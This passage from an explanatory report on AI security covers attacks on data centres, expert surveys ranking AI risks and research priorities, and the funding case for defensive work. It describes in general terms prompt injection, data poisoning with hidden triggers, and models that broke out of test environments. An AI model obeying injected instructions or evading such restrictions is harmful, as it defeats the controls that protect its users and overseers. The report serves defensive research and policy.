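People can also attack the buildings where AI runs. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Amazon reported that drones had struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a strike nearby had damaged another in Bahrain. The attacks damaged buildings and cut power, and firefighting caused water damage. These data centres also served banks and other businesses, so the attackers may not have been targeting AI in particular.

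Individuals have planned such attacks too. In 2021, the FBI arrested Seth Pendley, a Texan who wanted to blow up an Amazon data centre in Virginia, after he tried to get explosives from an undercover agent. According to the US Justice Department, he hoped to destroy about 70% of the internet. One bomb could not have done that, because large providers keep copies of data and spare computers elsewhere.

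Spare capacity protects AI services in the same way, but it helps less when a company's newest model needs most of the chips on one site. Regular checkpoints would limit the lost training to hours or days, but replacing thousands of damaged chips could take months. Fences and guards offer some protection against a person with a bomb, but only a government is likely to have the air defences to stop a military drone attack.

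### Ordinary problems and new ones

Weight theft, tampered packages and attacks on buildings are ordinary security problems with unusually high stakes. Banks, software companies and armies have dealt with versions of them for decades, so AI companies mostly need to apply known methods more strictly. However, model weights that are worth billions and can't be recalled once stolen justify stronger protection than most businesses have needed.

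More importantly, prompt injection and data poisoning pose a new problem because the flaws behind them are harder to fix than ordinary software flaws. When an ordinary program has a flaw, a programmer can usually find the faulty code, change it and check that the attack no longer works. A model has no single line of code that makes it follow instructions in a stranger's email or respond to a hidden trigger. More training can make the attack succeed less often, but a series of failed attacks doesn't prove that the next one will fail.

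Older security methods can still limit the damage from these new attacks. A bank may not know how to stop an email from fooling its AI assistant, but it can block the assistant from moving money. This becomes harder as companies give agents more work, because an agent that handles payments needs some access to accounts.

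## Expert surveys and research agendas

AI companies, governments and funders can't work on every weakness at once, so researchers have asked experts which risks are worst and which research would do most to reduce them. The two answers can be very different.

### Rating the risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries, run in three rounds between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times and see the group's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds, so they can learn from each other without deferring to whoever is most senior. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but the researchers say the bank didn't influence the results.

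The experts rated only those of the 24 listed risks that they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years. The middle level, "substantial", included 1–99 casualties or losses of $1–100 million. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. The experts did this twice, first assuming no new precautions against AI risks and then assuming pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

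The survey treated cyberattacks and weapons as a single risk, which 84 of the experts said they knew about. Its average severity was 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest with dangerous AI capabilities and competition between developers. False information, in fifth place, scored 3.44, only 0.05 lower, so the order of the top five means little. On average, the experts gave cyberattacks and weapons a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, or 12% with precautions.

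Each of the 272 experts could also name up to three risks that worried them most. The category of cyberattacks and weapons came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, compared with the 12.5% expected for each risk if everyone had picked three at random.

### What the 21% hides

Saeri and colleagues give a 95% interval of 15.1% to 27.5% for the average, but individual answers varied much more. If all 84 experts answered, the interval implies a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points, which is larger than the average. Since nobody can answer below zero, many experts must have put the chance of catastrophe well below 21%, and others far above it.

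Some of this disagreement may come from different readings of the question. One expert argued that AI-assisted cyberattacks already cost far more than the catastrophic level, which the expert gave as "$20b per year". That comes to $100 billion over five years, so this expert had apparently added up the losses from many ordinary crimes. Others may have imagined a single disaster. Suppose a fifth of the experts added up ordinary losses and answered 90%, while the rest imagined a single disaster and answered 4%. The average would be about 21%, although no expert had given an answer close to that.

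The probabilities may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists over trained forecasters because the questions required technical knowledge, but they acknowledge that specialists tend to give higher probabilities for extreme outcomes. People who worry about AI are also more likely to join such a study. The team invited 826 experts directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them took part. Some of the other participants put themselves forward.

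The experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even with precautions. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 71%. They aren't independent, so the panel's implied total is lower, and Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the figures this way. Still, such a high result is a reason to use the numbers to compare risks rather than as forecasts.

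Expert forecasts have been wrong in both directions. Forecasters overestimated how well novices with AI would do in the laboratory biology trial, but AISI's November 2025 estimate of how fast AI hacking ability was growing soon proved too low. The Delphi panel gave its last answers that same month, before any model had finished AISI's 32-step cyber range and before ARTEX existed, so the same experts might answer quite differently now.

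### Ranking research

A serious risk can still be a poor research topic, because there may be no promising project or plenty of people may already be working on it. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask how easily anyone could reduce each risk. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked a similar question about 105 research areas. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025.

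The respondents rated each area from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. Importance meant whether solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or costing more than $10 billion. Tractability meant whether an extra $10 million over two years would lead to measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues ranked the areas by multiplying the two averages. Tests of AI hacking ability came fifth, with 4.50 for importance and 4.25 for tractability, but only four people rated them.

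Several kinds of security engineering rated high on importance but low on tractability. One was confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data while a computer processes it. O'Brien and colleagues think such work needs more money and time than their question allowed.

Gekker and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about confidential computing by a different method. They interviewed five experts and drew up a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society then added to the list at a workshop and scored the projects for importance. Seven more experts scored the effort each project would take, and two researchers counted the existing public efforts. The formula for cost-effectiveness was:

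cost-effectiveness = importance ÷ (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The "+ 1" stands for the new project, which is assumed to contribute as much as each existing one. If three groups are already working on a problem, a fourth gets a quarter of the credit. The last column of the table shows the formula's denominator, calculated from the published scores.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness | Effort × (existing efforts + 1) |
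|---|---|---|---|
| National deterrence strategy | 46.9 | 0.18 | 260 |
| Sharing threat intelligence with AI companies | 46.8 | 0.14 | 330 |
| Permission frameworks for AI agents | 46.0 | 0.03 | about 1,500 |
| Confidential computing | 42.7 | 0.02 | about 2,000 |
| Auditing protocols | 36.8 | 1.74 | 21 |
| Red-teaming specifications | 18.0 | 1.27 | 14 |
| Resource hub | 8.8 | 2.29 | 4 |

A national deterrence strategy would set out how the US government would respond, for example with sanctions, if another country stole or sabotaged American AI systems. It ranked first for importance, but several government departments would have to agree on it. The resource hub, a public collection of security tools and guidance, ranked first for cost-effectiveness. The deterrence strategy scored more than five times as high as the hub on importance, but its figure in the last column is nearly 70 times as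 large.

Red-teaming specifications are standards for hiring people to attack a system and find its weaknesses. They came second in the published cost-effectiveness ranking because, although they are only moderately important, writing a standard takes far less work than designing new hardware.

The right ranking to use depends on the budget. Someone with a small grant can build a resource hub but cannot write a government's deterrence policy. A government that chose only the most cost-effective projects would have several useful documents but no plan for responding to the theft of a leading model.

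#### How much one vote matters

Gekker and colleagues converted the importance scores from a scale of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging, to match the descriptions they had given participants. A top score therefore counts ten times as much as the second-highest. They acknowledge that the conversion may amplify extreme ratings.

The published averages and standard deviations imply that nine people rated the deterrence strategy and four of them gave it a 5. If one of the four had given it a 4, its average would have fallen from 46.9 to 36.9, and it would have dropped from first place to sixth. The resource hub's first place for cost-effectiveness depends even more on a single vote. Only one of its twelve raters gave it a 5, and if that person had chosen 4, the hub would have fallen out of the top ten.

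The exact order is therefore unreliable, but the broad contrast between the two rankings is more reliable. If a few people changed their scores, confidential computing would still be rated hard and a resource hub easy. O'Brien and colleagues asked different questions of a separately recruited group and also found confidential computing important but hard.

#### Commercial interests

Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, the company that tests models on current software, and two of them co-founded it and own shares. Irregular sells red-teaming, evaluations and audits, and the paper recommends more work on standards for red-teaming and auditing. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for overseeing AI agents, another area where the paper recommends work.

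Gekker and colleagues disclose all this. RAND, where several of the other authors work, sent the paper to reviewers with no financial interest in the organisations it might affect. The reviewers saw the disclosure and had to consider whether the method could favour the authors' businesses and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. Such a review should catch exaggerated claims, but it can't change who was invited to the workshop.

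Auditing protocols had the second-highest score for cost-effectiveness, but they are missing from the published top ten for cost-effectiveness and appear only under importance. This counts against simple self-interest, because authors trying to promote Irregular's services would have had good reason to include them in both.

### The Singapore meeting

In May 2026, researchers, companies and government bodies met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of competing companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei.

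On cyber misuse, they called for better models of how attackers might use AI and harder tests of its hacking ability. They also wanted tools that help defenders more than attackers, and faster patching, including in critical infrastructure. They recommended monitoring groups of agents for coordinated attacks and checking what open-weight models could do if someone retrained them to cause harm. They also proposed a shared system for reporting serious incidents, comparing it to how rival aircraft makers pool accident data.

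A similar meeting in 2025 divided the field into assessing risks, developing safer systems and controlling systems after release. The 2026 meeting added a fourth area, societal resilience, because the growing number of incidents showed that prevention alone wasn't enough. Resilience means preparing society to withstand attacks and recover from them, for example by keeping a hospital running while its computers are down. One Delphi expert similarly compared large cyberattacks to earthquakes, which people can't stop but can prepare for and rebuild after.

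The contributors agreed on what belonged on the list but not on which items should come first. The lack of an agreed order makes the list less useful for dividing up a budget, though it probably made it easier for competing companies and countries to agree. The contributors also thought that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so research won't help much if companies don't adopt those methods.

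### Why agreement can mislead

Experts tend to read the same reports and attend the same meetings. The Singapore organisers based their first draft partly on the *International AI Safety Report*, whose chair, Yoshua Bengio, also sat on the meeting's steering committee. The meeting's list is therefore not independent of that report.

If n experts' errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ, averaging their answers is only as accurate as averaging those of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent experts. For 84 experts and a correlation of 0.2 (an invented figure), that is about five. One Delphi expert used METR's measurements of the length of tasks agents can complete to argue that, by 2030, agents would be able to overcome any present-day security challenge. If the trend in task length slows, everyone who relied on it will have made the same mistake, and asking more people who rely on it won't correct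 that mistake.

The way organisers introduce a topic can also influence a whole group. At the workshop on AI agents that Jenkins and colleagues describe, all 30 experts first heard a presentation that used one agent, OpenClaw, as its example. This gave people from different fields a common starting point, but it may have drawn their attention to that agent's problems. The organisers partly guarded against groupthink by having participants write down ideas alone before discussing them.

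That workshop produced no scores, but discussion can reveal conflicts between priorities that would not show up in a ranking. For example, investigators need detailed records to trace what an agent did wrong, but those records may contain the private information that security is supposed to protect. An expert could rate both record-keeping and privacy 5 out of 5 without noticing the conflict.

Expert judgements are most useful when the experts give reasons that others can check. The National Academies expect attackers to benefit first, and measuring how long repairs take would test their reasons. A 21% probability given without reasons can't be tested until 2030, and even then a single outcome would be little evidence of whether 21% was right.

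### The missing physical attacks

Physical attacks get much less attention than digital ones. Gekker and colleagues define AI security as the overlap between AI and cybersecurity, so a drone attack on a crowd would largely fall outside it. Neither of their top-ten lists includes a project aimed at people who use AI to carry out physical attacks.

The Delphi study combines weapons with cyberattacks, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 21% comes from each. Saeri and colleagues published five experts' comments on this risk. Four are entirely about cyberattacks or cybercrime, and the fifth mentions robotics and biological and chemical tools only in passing.

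The Singapore meeting did more, but mostly on biological and chemical weapons. Its contributors recommended screening orders for synthetic DNA, which someone could use to make a virus, and measuring how much AI helps would-be attackers. They also suggested simulations to give early warning if general-purpose AI made it easy for many people to misuse autonomous drones. However, the meeting gave cyber misuse a separate list of priorities but didn't do the same for drones and robots, and it excluded self-driving cars from its scope.

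Experts may have judged physical attacks less urgent, which would fit the small number of recorded cases. But the panels consisted mainly of specialists in AI, cybersecurity and policy, and most of the questions were about those fields. A panel that included engineers from water utilities, drone manufacturers and police bomb squads might produce a different list.

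## The argument for making security research a priority

The case for this research predates the attacks that now support it. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) made an early version of it in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. They drafted the paper with help from attendees of a 2015 conference, and more than 8,000 people signed an open letter based on it.

They listed security as one of four kinds of research that would help AI systems behave as intended. The other three were proving that a system meets its specification, checking that the specification describes the right behavior, and making sure people can still step in once the system is running.

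They compared the cost of research on very capable AI to home insurance. A fire is unlikely, but the premium is small enough to be worth paying. Likewise, a modest research budget is justified as long as such AI has a real chance of arriving in the foreseeable future. They didn't know whether AI would make security easier or harder in the long run. One reason to expect it to become easier was that cryptography seemed to favour defenders, but that reason looks weaker now that AI companies have found flaws in some cryptography.

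### The recommendations of 2018

Brundage and colleagues worried about a vicious circle. Policymakers who don't understand AI may write bad rules. Researchers who fear bad rules, lost funding or a damaged reputation may then avoid talking about misuse, which leaves policymakers no better informed.

Two of their four recommendations are meant to break this circle. One is that policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. The other is that researchers should let the risk of misuse influence what they work on, and warn the people concerned when they foresee harm. The remaining two are to borrow methods from fields with more experience of dual-use work, such as computer security, and to bring more people into the discussion, including ethicists, businesses and the general public.

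They also proposed four areas of research. One was applying computer security methods to AI, such as red-teaming, confidential reporting of flaws and hardware that resists copying. Another was openness, including whether researchers should assess the risks of a result before publishing it, and whether companies should let customers use a model through a central service without handing it over. Companies now sell access to most of the leading models this way, which let Anthropic see what attackers were doing with its models in 2025.

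The remaining areas were a culture of responsibility and a mix of technical and policy measures. The first covers education, ethical standards and whistleblower protection. The second includes protecting privacy, distributing AI-based defences widely and monitoring the hardware and data that go into AI.

### Reasons not to wait

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) argues that the work should start early. It cites an estimate from a report for the US Defense Department that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety occur early in its development. The internet's designers built it as an academic tool without security in mind, and decades of patches have not fully made up for that.

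Solutions also need time to be tested. In the 19th century, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and it took years for anyone to find the mistake in it. A new defence for AI could contain a similar mistake, and if people adopt it in a hurry, attackers may find it first.

Hendrycks and colleagues didn't expect companies to solve the problem unprompted. Competition had already led Boeing to take shortcuts on the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. The researchers called the danger of AI-driven hacking speculative, but noted that neural networks were quickly learning to write code and recommended research on techniques that are clearly defensive.

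### The argument in five premises

Taken together, these papers support an argument with five premises:

1. Attacks involving AI do great harm, or soon will.
2. More capable AI will increase the harm unless somebody acts.
3. Research can reduce the harm.
4. Too little of this research is happening.
5. Work done now is worth more than the same work done later.

There is little reason to expand the research unless all of the first four hold. If only the fifth fails, the research might still be worth doing, but it could wait.

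### Harm that ordinary precautions could prevent

Britain's NCSC judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen. If so, organisations may need better passwords and faster updates more than new research.

But organisations have had this advice for years, and many still don't follow it. The models that investigators have identified in real attacks are also weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into AISI's hardest test network in every run. And even a company with excellent security habits would have relied on elliptic curves, because everybody did.

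The losses are already large enough to justify a lot of research, provided it leads to something people use. The Binance theft alone cost about $3.45 billion, not counting the money that investigators and exchanges froze or intercepted. A $100 million research programme with a 3% chance of preventing one such loss would pay for itself on average. However, the 3% is an assumption that anyone could make about a project they favour.

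The evidence of harm is much weaker for physical attacks. There are few recorded cases, and in most of them the attacker might have managed without AI. The premise here depends mainly on what drones and robots will be able to do in a few years, so it supports cheap preparation better than a large programme.

### Defenders get better tools too

Defenders can use the same models as attackers. Attackers may well gain first, but the net effect also depends on who the defenders are. A large software company can search its code with a new model and release a patch within days. A small hospital can buy the same model but may have nobody to act on what it finds.

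Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 large companies each suffer ten break-ins a year and 10,000 small organisations each suffer one every ten years, so that each group has 1,000 break-ins a year. If AI halves the rate at the large companies and doubles it at the small organisations, the total rises from 2,000 to 2,500. AI would have helped the large companies, which have the best security staff, and those staff are the people most likely to be asked whether AI helps defenders.

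The premise therefore still holds, but in a narrower form. More capable AI raises the risk for people who can't use it to defend themselves, at least until somebody helps them. Brundage and colleagues asked which institutions could distribute AI-based defences widely, and that question matters more now that such defences exist.

### What research can fix

Even defensive research can help attackers. For example, criminals as well as developers can learn from a paper that explains how to trick an AI agent. Other projects, such as faster ways of installing patches or stricter limits on what an agent may do, carry much less of this risk because they are hard to use in an attack.

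Researchers have published more on attacks, the risky kind of research, than on defences. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) counted 644 papers on attacks and 518 on defences among those cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. In another 15 surveys, the average ratio was 2.15 to 1. The imbalance was largest at computer vision conferences, where papers on attacks outnumbered those on defences by at least 4.6 to 1. The four main security conferences also had more papers on attacks, while several leading general AI conferences had slightly more on defences.

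Zhang thinks academic incentives explain much of this. An attack is publishable if it breaks one version of one model under favourable conditions, but a defence has to work for many models and against attackers who adapt to it, without making the system much less useful. Companies also keep many of their defences secret, so the gap looks larger in the public record than it is.

A count of papers doesn't show whether attack or defence papers are more valuable. Researchers may need to learn how a new technology fails before they can protect it, as Zhang acknowledges. When Nasr, Carlini and colleagues defeated most of 12 published defences, their attacks spared developers from relying on protection that didn't work. But extra funding will probably produce more attack research unless researchers' incentives also change.

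A harder objection is that preventing many incidents required no new research. Anthropic's test environments were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but nobody checked that they were. Binance let a stranger's code run on an engineer's work computer. On this view, companies know what to do but lack a strong enough reason to do it.

The benefit of a defence is roughly the share of attacks it stops multiplied by the share of organisations that use it. If a method stops 90% of attacks but only 20% of organisations use it, it prevents 18% of all attacks. Improving the method to stop 95% raises this to 19%, while doubling its use instead raises it to 36%.

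Research can still help with adoption by making a defence cheaper or turning it on by default. Hendrycks and colleagues add that regulators can set stricter and less intrusive standards when ready-made solutions exist. But getting a company to accept a delay or an expense that mainly protects other people takes liability, regulation or pressure from customers, which research alone can't supply.

Some problems also have no adequate solution for companies to adopt. Nobody knows how to stop prompt injection completely or how to keep the most capable states from stealing model weights. The premise is strongest for these problems. When a problem has a known solution, a funder should first ask why people aren't using it.

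### Who pays for security

Security does not look neglected. The research company Gartner expects the world to spend $247.5 billion on information security in 2026, according to Software Strategies Blog. Gartner (2026) also forecasts that the narrower market for securing AI will grow from $2.8 billion in 2026 to $4.8 billion in 2027.

Most security spending protects whoever pays for it. Suppose 10,000 companies use the same free software library, and a flaw in it would cost each of them $1,000. Finding and fixing the flaw would cost $100,000 and save $10 million, but no single company would pay $100,000 to save $1,000. Companies can therefore spend heavily on security and still leave the library unprotected. Gekker and colleagues similarly argue that AI companies face attacks by governments and can't commercially justify all the protection they need.

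In March, the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that supports open-source software, announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security from seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. That would be about $2,600 for each of the 4,866 flaws that Anthropic's ledger listed as reported but not fixed. ADMIN Magazine's *Linux Foundation Announces New Funding to Bolster Open Source Security* quotes the announcement's warning that grants alone won't solve the problem. The $12.5 million doesn't include the companies' other security work.

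Philanthropic funding is growing faster. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving doesn't give a separate figure for security, and its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, was for research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

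| Spending | Amount | Who mainly benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Information security worldwide, 2026 | $247.5 billion | The buyers |
| Products for securing AI, 2026 | $2.8 billion | The buyers |
| Coefficient Giving: AI safety, security and field-building, 2026 | Over $1 billion | The public |
| Seven companies' grants for open-source security, March 2026 | $12.5 million | Everyone who uses the software |
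| AI Safety Fund, total funding | Over $10 million | The public |

The AI Safety Fund in the last row is a joint effort by leading developers and philanthropists, set up in 2023. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a grant for testing the hacking risks of AI agents and another for a benchmark and human trial on industrial control systems.

*A Genealogy of AI Safety* finds that government funding for AI safety overtook philanthropic funding around 2023. It also counts about $268 million of venture investment in safety start-ups, on which investors expect a return.

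Counts of papers show similar growth. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used AI models to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences. Safety research rose from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Over the whole period, 549 papers (0.8%) were about attacking AI models or making them resist attacks. None of the ten conferences specialises in computer security, so this count misses much of the security research.

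The share also depends on what counts as safety. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) combined safety with reliability and covered only papers on generative AI. By that measure, the share was 14% at universities and 20% at companies between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies published very little about the safety of agents, even though they were already selling agents.

Shared protection appears to be short of money, since the grants for open-source software equal about one twenty-thousandth of what the world spends on information security. These figures don't show that security in general is neglected, however. For AI safety research, people may now be scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving names staff time as its main constraint and sees more promising projects than people to work on them. Manifund, a platform for charitable funding, reports that 43 of Coefficient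 Giving's 119 grant staff work in teams focused on AI. If people are scarcer, training a good security researcher could achieve more than giving another grant to a team that can't hire.

### Working now or later

Coefficient Giving argues that money received today is worth more to an organisation than money received in two years, because hiring and planning take time. The funder has an interest in this argument, since it is explaining its own decision to spend faster, but anyone who has tried to recruit a specialist team will be familiar with the delays.

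One objection to prioritizing this research now is that it may not apply to future systems. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues argued that too much work on attacks against AI assumed the attacker could make only tiny changes to an image. Real attackers can change an image as much as they like, and most of the attacks that now worry developers use text. Another objection is that future AI may do the same research for much less money.

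Suppose a project costs $1 million today and will cost $200,000 in two years because AI will do most of the work. Waiting saves $800,000. If the finished project would prevent $500,000 of harm a year, waiting allows $1 million of harm, so it is better to start now. If it would prevent only $300,000 a year, it is better to wait.

Work that takes years whatever tools people have should therefore come first. Replacing the world's encryption is slow, for example, because even a perfect design does little good until millions of computers use it. Training people and agreeing on standards are slow too. Defences that don't depend on how a model works, such as limits on what an agent can access, are also worthwhile because they are likely to last. This is why people still recommend much of the 2018 agenda, including red-teaming, secure hardware and confidential reporting of flaws. A defence designed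 for the quirks of one model is much less worthwhile unless many people are using that model now.

### What developers can do now

AI companies can act on much of this without waiting for new research, for example by testing models before release. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, reports that all its members have published frameworks that treat advanced hacking as a key risk. Most frameworks cover the risk that a model could let unskilled people carry out sophisticated attacks, and the risk that it could carry out a whole attack by itself. OpenAI's highest threshold, "Critical", includes the ability to build working zero-day exploits for many well-protected systems without human help.

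Such tests can detect a dangerous model, as OpenAI's assessment of the Astra models shows, but they reduce harm only if the company acts on the results. Thresholds that depend on words like "significant" leave that decision to the developer's judgement. The Forum also notes that most thresholds concern unskilled attackers, although expert hackers working for governments might be able to do the most damage.

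Developers can also give defenders a head start by letting them use a strong model, or learn what it has found, before attackers can. Anthropic shared its lattice results with outside cryptographers two weeks before publishing them. Suppose that once a model is public, attackers find a given flaw at an average rate of two times a year, and that repairs take three months. Without a head start, attackers have a 39% chance of finding the flaw before defenders fix it. If defenders get the model a month earlier and attackers make no progress in that month, the chance falls to 28%. The speed of repairs limits this benefit, and the few fixes recorded so far in Anthropic's ledger suggest that the limit matters a lot.

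The strongest evidence is for restricting what agents can do. OpenAI has blocked its models from the live internet during training and testing, and Anthropic believes the same precaution would have prevented all four incidents it investigated. Restrictions need not make agents much less useful, since agents protected by the CaMeL system completed nearly as many test tasks as unprotected ones. Gartner predicts that by 2029, more than half of successful attacks on AI agents will exploit weak access controls or prompt injection, and good restrictions limit the damage from both.

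It is harder to judge whether AI makes code safer. AI systems in DARPA's contest patched most of the planted flaws, which shows that AI can repair some code, but not that it writes code with fewer flaws than a person does. Experts in the study by Gekker and colleagues ranked research on writing more secure code fifth for importance. A developer could test its progress by giving people and models the same programming tasks and having independent testers attack the results.

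To protect model weights, Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its systems. There is no public record of such a limit stopping a theft, though a company might not announce it if one did.

Incident reports can help developers find other incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching old records after another incident, and its published cases let other developers look for the same behaviour. But a report that arrives months late, as OpenAI's did in Australia, does little for a victim whose website is still open to attack. A fixed deadline for telling victims, separate from the deadline for a full investigation, would help at almost no cost.

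### Other priorities

Some researchers object that focusing on security takes attention from harms people already suffer. Silva and Oduro found that only 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of papers on AI ethics. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. They also point out that most companies' frameworks require action when a model becomes good at hacking or weapons work, but not when it discriminates. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions.

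Silva and Oduro's data don't clearly show that safety displaced ethics. The number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled between 2020 and 2025, and their share of all papers stayed at roughly 5–7%. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that part of the contrast comes from the definitions, which usually classed social bias as ethics. But they checked the wording separately and found that only 3 of 254 papers that focused on race described racial harm as a safety problem.

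Their criticism applies to security measures as well as to budgets. They cite research in which filters for toxic language harmed some racial groups, especially speakers of African American English. A filter meant to catch hackers or bombers could likewise block innocent people in some groups more often than in others. Developers should measure this disparity before releasing a filter. Doing so would also make the filter a better security tool, because every false alarm takes an investigator's time.

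Another complaint is that people who recommend security research often sell security. Gekker and colleagues disclose that some of them could profit from their own recommendations. AI companies can profit twice, by selling one customer a model that finds flaws and another customer a model that fixes them. Brundage and colleagues raised a related concern, warning companies not to use fears of misuse as an excuse for commercially motivated secrecy. They wanted anyone who restricts research to explain why publicly.

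A financial interest is a reason to look for other evidence. Such evidence exists for restricting agents, because AISI, a government body, reached the same conclusion from its own incident. The case for more audits of AI companies depends more on expert judgement, including that of people who sell audits. Funders can also favour work whose results anyone can use and check, so that they rely less on sellers' claims.

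The most ambitious alternative is to slow AI development. The hacking ability of AI models has been doubling every few months, while some flaws take years to fix. A slowdown would give every defender more time, and nobody would need to know in advance which flaws matter most.

How much this would help depends on how long repairs take. Suppose attackers initially find a given flaw at a rate of 0.5 per year, and better AI keeps increasing that rate. The table shows their chance of finding the flaw before defenders have fixed it everywhere.

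| Attackers' rate of discovery | One-year repair | Six-month repair |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every six months | 66% | 30% |
| Doubles every year | 51% | 26% |
| Stays the same | 39% | 22% |

If the repair takes a year, halving that time does more good than stopping all progress by attackers. For a four-year repair, such as replacing a type of encryption, stopping their progress does more good. With the rate doubling every six months, attackers are almost certain to win, and their chance is still above 99% if research halves the repair time to two years. Stopping their progress would cut the chance to 86%. The case for slowing development, rather than speeding up repairs, is therefore stronger where repairs take longest.

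A real slowdown would be less complete than the one in the table, because no one could recall open-weight models and attackers would keep improving the software around them. Defenders would also wait longer for better tools. A slowdown would be hard to agree on too, because fear of falling behind foreign competitors can block regulation, as Hendrycks and colleagues note.

Smaller slowdowns are easier. OpenAI's chief research officer told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematics that might break cryptography, and some companies' frameworks set thresholds beyond which they would restrict a model's development or release. A wider agreement would need a way to check compliance, perhaps by monitoring computing hardware, which was already on the research agenda in 2018. Security researchers can't impose a slowdown, and a government that wanted one would have no reason to stop funding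 their work.
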